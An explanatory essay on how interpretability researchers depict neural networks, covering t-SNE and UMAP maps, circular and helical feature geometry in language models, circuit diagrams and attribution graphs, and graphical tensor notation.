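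For each point in the original space, t-SNE gives every other point a weight that is large for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The program then places the points on the page, calculates similar weights there, and gradually moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

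Both programs are designed to keep close neighbours close, but not to preserve the distance between clusters that are far apart. t-SNE also tends to even out the sizes of dense and loose clusters, so a cluster's size on the page means little. A PCA plot, by contrast, can put distant points on top of each other, but it never makes two points look farther apart than they are.

Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson demonstrated the problems with t-SNE in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a 2016 interactive article in *Distill*. They ran the program on simple artificial data whose shape they knew. Clusters of very different sizes looked about the same size on the maps, gaps between clusters changed with the perplexity setting, and random noise could form convincing clumps. They recommended looking at several maps with different settings. Wattenberg later helped write "Toy Models of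 Superposition".

Biologists also use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data badly, and that biologists should not use such maps to explore it. They wrote a program that fits the cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant, and found that by several measures the result kept as much of the original structure as t-SNE or UMAP did. Their warning also applies to maps of activations, although the harm depends on what researchers conclude from them.

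Prieto and colleagues used UMAP to map the vectors their network had learned for words. With 200 dimensions, words of the same kind, such as verbs or names, formed distinct clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they strengthened again when training penalized large weights. The points were coloured by word category, independently of UMAP, so it is meaningful that each cluster has mostly one colour. The gaps between clusters are harder to interpret. Prieto and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why having too few dimensions and penalizing large weights should push related words together.

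Researchers can also look for clusters without flattening the data first. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) link all activations within a certain distance of each other, count the separate groups, and repeat with larger distances. For example, three points at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line form three groups at first, two once the distance reaches 1, and one when it reaches 9. A grouping that lasts over a wide range of distances is probably not an accident of choosing one particular distance. Athreya and Rosen still have to draw the results, which they do with flow diagrams and heat maps. They also chose to track only separate groups, not loops, so their method would not reveal whether a set of points lies on a circle.

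### A circle of weekdays

The circles in modular addition came from small networks trained only on that task. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar shapes in language models trained on ordinary text. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder would describe a circle with many similar directions, each covering part of it. So they grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and examined PCA plots of the results.

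In GPT-2, researchers found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They identified these groups by eye, but they also wrote a statistical test for features that cannot be split into simpler ones. Among 1,000 groups, the test ranked the three circles 9th, 15th and 28th. This supported what they had seen, but someone using the test alone would have had to examine eight other groups before reaching the first circle.

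The published plots show the components in which the circles are clearest, usually the second and third. The first component mostly represents how strongly the feature is active, which appears in the plots as distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues note that the whole shape may be better thought of as a cone.

Plots therefore led researchers to these particular circles, but not to the general hypothesis. Earlier researchers had found circles in modular addition and a helix in GPT-2's representation of word positions, and speculated that features might form curved surfaces. The paper that made the arrows famous, by Elhage and colleagues, included an appendix on multidimensional features.

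The circle may come from patterns in the text rather than from the network. Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to their records of which month names appeared in which passages, without using a network, and the 12 months still formed a circle. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages, which is enough to produce the circle.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but got only 8 of 49 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

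*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model starts from a circle of months, but it then adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. It does not move around the circle the way the clock algorithm does, although the circle makes that a natural conclusion.

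The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. A model that had worked around a circle of 12 would have represented February but not 14. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Only 28 neurons in one layer performed most of this computation, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

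These results do not contradict those of Engels and colleagues. The circle holds the starting month, and changing the month there changes the answer. But the addition happens at layer 18, at the end of the question, and Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 did have other circles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months.

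### Between Monday and Tuesday

A plot of the days of the week has only seven groups of points. Drawing a ring through them suggests that the positions in between, such as halfway from Monday to Tuesday, also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday.

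Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction that represents lateness, almost at right angles to the ring, made the predicted time up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model does represent the time of day, but in a direction that a plot of the ring doesn't show.

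For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days and moved inward as the sentence became less certain, so uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps in the ring either. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Removing that shift left seven clusters.

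An earlier team had moved activations around the ring and seen the output change smoothly, which looked like evidence for a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues explain that this team intervened at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta's team intervened at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that low sensitivity may not mark the places a model uses. Weekdays were also likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. A quantity with more values would better test whether models use curves.

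### Counting along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks such a quantity, the number of characters in a line. If a text has lines of at most 50 characters, the model has to predict when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it must somehow keep count of the characters.

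Researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variation, and the averages formed a long, twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. The curve looks like a helix when plotted in the first three components, and a second plot is needed to show the other three. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues remark that in interpretability the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

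A straight arrow would have passed one common test, because a formula that estimates the count from a single direction accounts for 98.5 per cent of the count's variation. That result does not show that the model stores the count along a line. To keep 150 positions far enough apart on a line, the activation for 150 would have to be enormously longer than the one for 1. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. A curve winding through six dimensions keeps the positions apart without such long activations or so many dimensions.

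The curve also makes it easy to compare the current line's count with the length of the previous line, which the model represents with a similar curve. One attention head effectively rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a line length slightly greater than itself. The head then gives most weight to the previous line break just as the current line is about to run out of room. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

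Gurnee and colleagues tested this with interventions. Removing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

The team reports that it first came to suspect a curve from an attribution graph, after making little progress without one. The graph showed separate features for overlapping ranges of the count, for example 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Several of these features were often active at once, with different strengths, which suggested that they were pieces of something continuous. The team plotted the curve afterward, and the plots helped them see how the heads lined the two curves up.

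So a method built on separate arrows led to the curve, as it had for Engels and colleagues. Ten features cover all 150 counts, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They prefer the curve where they can find it, because separate features take many more parts to describe the process. But finding the curve took a lot of work, even though they already knew which quantity to look for.

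Bhalla and colleagues examined how well sparse autoencoders handle curves in general. An autoencoder can describe a curve with a few directions that are all used along its whole length, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, with several redundant directions covering some stretches. A page of examples for any single feature would therefore not reveal the curve. They propose searching for groups of features that tend to be active together, or that rarely are, and argue that shapes rather than single directions should be the basic units of interpretability.

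That proposal could repeat the mistake it is meant to correct if researchers start to assume that a clear shape makes a model work. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of a model received extra training to make its character counts follow the helix closely, and another received extra training on breaking lines. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit to the helix, the first version reached 0.93 and the second 0.73, barely above the original model's 0.69. But the first version was worse at breaking lines, with an average error of 7.3 characters compared with 4.6 for the second.

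## Circuit diagrams of how a model produces an answer

Gurnee and colleagues first suspected a curve because of an attribution graph, a recent kind of circuit diagram that draws parts of a model's calculation as boxes and the influence of one part on another as arrows. Most of the depictions so far show what one part of a network responds to, or how activations lie in space. A circuit diagram is supposed to show how several parts together produce an answer. Researchers have drawn these diagrams with similar boxes and arrows since 2020, but the arrows have meant quite different things.

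### Windows, body and wheels

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay in *Distill*, made three claims that they called deliberately speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and often to single neurons.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

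Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's did.

They also compared their work to early microscopy. In their account, scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The book gave biologists something new to study, and Olah and colleagues hoped that pictures of neurons would do the same for people studying networks. Researchers would trace individual neurons and weights, for thousands of hours if necessary, instead of seeking a simple explanation of a whole network.

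One circuit diagram shows how GoogLeNet detects cars. Synthetic images represent three neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and arrows lead from these to a car neuron in the next layer. Each arrow stands for a small grid of weights, which shows where in the picture that part should be. Suppose windows add 1 at the top and subtract 1 at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. An upright car then scores 1 + 1 = 2, and an upside-down car scores −2, which the network replaces with zero.

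This is better evidence than the row of images from edges to objects, because it includes the weights that connect the neurons. It also lets researchers predict what will happen if they edit those weights. The essay's strongest test concerns simpler neurons that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues set all the weights for a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original.

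The car diagram could not continue into the next layer in the same style, because GoogLeNet has no separate car neuron there and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and saw it as a serious problem for their programme. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single arrow between them stands for 25 possible connections.

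### What the word "circuit" borrows

In electronics, a circuit is a set of components with known functions, joined by wires. In neuroscience, it is a group of connected nerve cells whose joint function researchers have to work out by recording from, stimulating or disabling the cells. "Zoom In" borrows from both fields. The neurons it describes excite and inhibit one another, and some of its circuits compute AND, OR and XOR ("exclusive or"). Several of its tests come from research on animal vision. The neuroscience comparison has lasted, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes the whole subfield as inspired by neuroscience. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) also compared a network to a computer program with unexplained variables, such as "is_wheel = ???".

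The comparison with electronic circuits is misleading about missing arrows. If an electrical diagram has no wire between two components, an engineer can usually assume that neither affects the other directly. But in a neural network, weights typically connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next, and in a transformer the residual stream connects every part to every later part. A circuit diagram with a few arrows therefore omits connections that exist in the model, and its accuracy depends on how researchers chose which ones to omit.

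The usual definition makes this selection explicit by describing a circuit as a subgraph, or part of a larger graph, that is responsible for some behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) still uses this definition.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) drew a circuit for a task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task was to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, in this case "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The scores differed by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

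A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occur twice, and choosing the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does something similar, using 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
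| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and record that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Detect the repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Stop the name mover heads from giving weight to "John" |
| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Give weight to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they give weight to |
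| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name mover heads are missing |

To decide where the arrows should go, Wang and colleagues used an intervention they call path patching:

1. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to".
2. They chose a head and a destination, such as the final scores. They replaced the head's output with its output from the three-name sentence, but only along the direct route to that destination. Other heads on the way kept their original outputs.
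3. They ran the rest of the model and measured how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" had changed.

The researchers began at the final scores and worked backward. Three heads in the last few layers clearly raised the score for "Mary", and they called these the name movers. They then looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attended, found four, and continued toward the input.

An arrow found this way shows that one head influences another, but not what either head does. Wang and colleagues did further tests before naming the groups. The name movers gave an average weight of 0.59 to the right name. To test whether these heads copied names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would add if it gave all its weight to a particular name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an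 average head.

Wang and colleagues started with the tidy three-step procedure in mind, but path patching also led them to two heads that did not fit it. These heads lowered the score of the correct name. The researchers speculate that the heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The diagram leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP after the first, but not when they removed all of these later MLPs at once. The diagram also explains only part of the answer. Because the comparison sentences contain names in the same places, path patching can reveal which heads make the model choose "Mary" over "John", but not why it expects a name at all.

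### A graph for a single prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains the method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They again compare features to cells, but warn readers not to take this too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not.

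Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

In tests on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version with substitute MLPs chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the substitute missed. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 8, an error node supplies the other 2. Nobody can interpret the error node, but its size shows how much the features fail to explain. The researchers also fix the attention weights at their values from the original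 model. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because a worse substitute would also match exactly, with larger errors added back.

The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it comes from, multiplied by a weight. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the arrows pointing to it. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and the weight from it to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 1.5. If a "state" feature adds 0.4 and an error node adds 0.1, the "Texas" feature receives 2.0 in total.

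The full diagram for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes the weaker ones, and the researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes in the published diagrams. In the diagram for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", an arrow leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" lead to "say Austin".

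The researchers tested these arrows by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state on the way to its answer.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They acknowledge this and say that changes in the model's answer are the most important evidence.

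One graph changed the researchers' minds about how a model writes rhymes. When asked for a rhyming couplet, the model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but the graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. The graph was useful because it covered every position in the text, including the line break, where the researchers had not expected to find anything.

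Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Some failures occur because the method freezes attention. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but does not explain why the attention heads attended to that word. Anthropic's 2021 work on induction heads did explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that the new graph could be considered a kind of regression.

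Ameisen and colleagues also note that "circuit" has come to mean many different things. The marks in the three diagrams differ accordingly:

| Diagram | What a box stands for | What an arrow stands for | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car detector | A neuron | Weights stored in the network | Any image |
| Mary and John | A group of attention heads | An effect of swapping activations | One type of sentence |
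| Dallas and Austin | A hand-made group of features | An influence calculated in a substitute model | One prompt |

### How many boxes

Readers who see a diagram with six or seven boxes may suppose that only a few parts of the model matter. The share of the model that a circuit takes up depends heavily on how researchers count. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1 per cent of the model, counting each head separately at every word of the sentence. If each head is counted once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent.

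In an attribution graph, the number of nodes depends on a pruning threshold, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
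| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. The simplified diagrams also leave out "boring" features, such as those that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics. The team deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the most consistent finding of the project was how complex the model's calculations are, even for simple prompts. A reader who looks only at the simplified diagrams could easily conclude that the calculations are simple.

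### Parts that change their jobs

A box with a label also suggests a part with one fixed job. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a counterexample, because they do not normally move the name to the output but start doing so when researchers remove the regular name movers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar behaviour in a larger language model in 2023. After they removed one attention layer, a later layer made up for some of the loss.

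Backup heads make removal experiments hard to interpret. If removing a head has little effect, the head may be unimportant, or another head may have taken over. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, but an ordinary diagram has no mark for a part that becomes active only after another is damaged.

Another problem is that how important a part seems can depend on how researchers remove it. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every sentence in a dataset, and the model needs a value above 5 to do the task. The head seems essential if researchers set its output to zero, which ruins the answer, but irrelevant if they set it to its average, which is also 10 and so changes nothing. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the model needs this number, while averaging tests whether the number carries information that differs between sentences.

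Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages from the three-name sentences, because setting them to zero gave noisy results. The choice of replacement also affects a finished circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well the model still does the task when researchers remove everything outside the circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Joseph Miller and others that changing only how parts are removed can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the removal method.

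The labels in attribution graphs may be too broad. One "Texas" feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that does not matter for that prompt but could for another. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" could therefore contain different features from one prompt to the next.

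### More than one route

The full graph for the Dallas prompt contains a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The simplified diagram is easy to read as a single route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues say that almost every prompt they investigated had several parallel routes.

For example, to calculate 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same.

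The last-digit route also needs an intermediate step. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature could detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers in the same positions, so the feature's totals for these two pairs have the same combined value as its totals for the first two. At least one of them must therefore also activate the feature, even though neither adds up to 5. A single feature therefore can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. In this case, the arithmetic itself explains why the graph has intermediate features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

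The number of steps in a graph also depends on the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same problem in a small artificial model whose true circuit was known. The substitute replaced a long chain with several short routes that gave the same outputs, and the training penalty that limits the number of active features encouraged this.

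It is also possible for several circuits to fit one behaviour equally well. Suppose the "exclusive or" network from the 1960s has two identical copies of its hidden unit, H1 and H2. When both inputs are on, each copy sends −2 to the output unit, whose total should then stay below its threshold of 0.5:

| Hidden units present | Output unit's total when both inputs are on | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
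| H1 and H2 | 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2 | Yes |
| H1 only | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Yes |
| H2 only | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Yes |
| Neither | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |

If either of two units, H1 and H2, is enough to produce a model's answer, a researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that works will find two, one with H1 and one with H2, and could publish either. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in small networks trained to compute logical functions. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

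Wang and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They required a circuit to be faithful, complete (including every part the model uses for the task) and minimal (having no irrelevant parts). The circuit with only H1 would fail a completeness test, because removing H1 breaks the circuit but not the whole network. Their own circuit did better than a simpler one, but failed the hardest of these tests.

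### Networks that suit the diagram

One response is to change the network. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then remove most of the network to leave a small circuit that people could understand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this weight-sparse training as a way to make networks interpretable by design.

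In such a network, many weights between neurons are zero, so a diagram can accurately leave out those arrows without anyone having to judge which connections are important. However, these networks were less capable than ordinary ones, and OpenAI had difficulty making them larger while keeping them interpretable. The results also provide little evidence about whether ordinary models have small circuits, because OpenAI had trained these networks to have few connections.

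As with feature visualization, the diagrams can be defended more simply as hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs this way and test the main arrows with interventions. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results, which protects against reading a pattern into them afterwards. They could still miss whatever the graph leaves out, and they warn that their method could easily overlook a calculation that matters for safety.

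### Graphs drawn and labelled by software

Anthropic's method soon spread to other groups. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several have re-implemented it, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors* credits Anthropic's work with a resurgence of circuit analysis. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, draws attribution graphs for public models with the same interface as the original papers. Lindsey and colleagues call this interface one of their most important contributions and say that the raw data of an attribution graph is not particularly useful without it.

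CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, makes it easier to compare methods for finding circuits. It includes 13 such methods and six kinds of check, and can apply them all to the same task. Researchers can then see whether two methods agree, and whether a circuit still looks faithful when parts of the model are removed in a different way. This addresses the problem that Miller and others raised.

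It may do less to widen the narrow range of tasks. Many methods need pairs of prompts that differ in a specific way, like the sentences with two and three names. Seth and colleagues say that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because such pairs take work to write, and their program helps users make pairs from their own data. But seven of its 13 methods have so far been validated only on GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task.

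Software can also do the grouping and labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model a short description of each feature in a graph and asked it to sort the features into named groups. This cost about 3 to 61 cents per graph, whereas a researcher would need one or two hours. They tried it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, which require identifying a state or country before naming its capital. The program found a group for that state or country in 97 cases.

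Patel and colleagues also compared the program's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another language model was given ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to a given group. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time for human groups and 80.8 per cent for the program's groups when the program sorted the 50 most influential features. This test measures whether the features in a group have similar descriptions, not whether they do the same job in the model. The program has little basis for grouping features by job, since it ignores the arrows and each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

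The number of groups hardly changed with the number of features. Given the top 50 features, the program sorted about 27 of them into an average of 7.1 groups. Given all the features, it sorted about 208 into 8.3 groups. The human diagrams averaged 6.6 groups. The program follows instructions to merge similar groups and drop irrelevant ones, so its diagrams, like the human ones, have only a few boxes, however many features go into them.

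Software can draw far more graphs than people can, which could reduce the bias toward examples that researchers already expected to work. Patel and colleagues had their program label 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text, and a language model chose ten for people to review, two of which were interesting. In one, the model being studied had to continue "the highway begins to follow the North", and features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". But the language model that chose the graphs used handwritten criteria for interest, so it may favour graphs like those people already admire.

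Another problem with testing such programs on famous circuits is that a program that uses a language model could appear to discover a circuit when the model has memorized the published diagram. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which Claude identifies the paper by Wang and colleagues and lists the name movers, S-inhibition heads and other groups. The new tools help with comparison and reduce the work of labelling, but they also make it easier to produce more diagrams in the same style, and some of the tools may have learned that style from the original diagrams.

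### What a graph explains

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers too often assume there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without considering one level the true one, and a mechanism at one level can be a single part at another. On this view, a diagram of attention heads and a diagram of features could both explain the same answer well, and researchers should judge each by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

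Williams and colleagues also distinguish between a representation's vehicle, the activity inside the model, and its content, the thing in the world that it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both. A box labelled "Texas" also blurs the distinction. The label gives the content, while the vehicle is a set of features that a researcher grouped together for one prompt. Drawing the group as one box invites readers to treat it as a single thing that exists in the model.

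Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that a network contains one underlying explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can approximate more or less closely. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the network's activations at each layer. The "exclusive or" circuit with only H1 gives the right outputs but is not explanatorily faithful, because when both inputs are on, the output unit's total is 0 in this circuit and −2 in the full network.

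A pluralist like Williams could still use the H1 circuit to predict the network's answers, but not to plan an intervention, because it wrongly implies that removing H1 would break the network. So the two positions often lead to the same verdict in practice. They differ more over diagrams at different levels, such as heads and features, that both predict interventions correctly. The two Copenhagen graphs probably don't both do so, because they predict different results. If the model uses the seven-step chain, suppressing the Copenhagen features halfway along should weaken all the later ones. The cross-layer graph has no such chain, so it doesn't predict this weakening.

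## Diagrams that can be calculated with

A circuit diagram records what researchers have found by other means. They cannot derive new results by redrawing it according to fixed rules, whereas physicists can use such rules to turn a Feynman diagram into an integral. A few notations for neural networks also have rules of this kind. Rearranging a drawing according to these rules gives an equivalent calculation that may take far less work to carry out.

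### Boxes and wires

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose introduced the best known of these notations in 1971. It describes tensors, which here means arrays of numbers, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. Taylor (2024) sets out the rules in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. Each array is drawn as a box, with one wire for each index, or position number, needed to find an entry. A list has one wire and a table has two, one for rows and one for columns. Joining a wire from one box to a wire from another means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. For example, joining the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. No wire is left loose, so the result is a single number.

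Drawing arrays as boxes and their indices as wires makes long expressions easier to read. Taylor gives a formula that combines ten arrays using 13 different index letters, and a reader has to match up the letters to find out what kind of array it produces. In the drawing, every wire has a box at both ends, so the result must be a single number.

The drawing also displays different ways to do the same calculation. Suppose A is a table with 1000 rows and 10 columns, B has 10 rows and 1000 columns, and v is a list of 1000 numbers. Their product is a row of three boxes, with the size of each wire written on it:

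── 1000 ── A ── 10 ── B ── 1000 ── v

To join two boxes, a computer needs as many multiplications as the product of the sizes of all their wires, counting the shared wire once. There are two orders to choose from:

| Order | First join | Second join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (AB)v | 1000 × 10 × 1000 = 10,000,000 | 1000 × 1000 = 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 |
| A(Bv) | 10 × 1000 = 10,000 | 1000 × 10 = 10,000 | 20,000 |

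The answers are identical, but the first order takes 550 times as many multiplications. In symbols, only the brackets differ, while the drawing shows that joining A and B first removes the thin wire and leaves a box with two thick ones. The computation needed for a bad order can grow exponentially with the number of boxes. Taylor notes that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so the drawing shows the possible orders but not which one is best.

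In GPT-2 small, the value and output matrices of one attention head form a chain with wires of dimension 768, 64 and 768. Merging the two matrices, as Elhage and colleagues did in their equations, helps a person see what the head does overall, but applying the merged matrix to a word's activations takes six times as many multiplications as applying the two in turn.

Taylor also points out that many different sets of boxes give the same result. Doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the result unchanged, and more complicated changes can cancel in the same way. The ten numbers on the middle wire therefore have no fixed meaning of their own. The same was true of the two-neuron layer for food and questions, but drawing each neuron as a circle invited readers to label it, which a single wire marked "10" does not.

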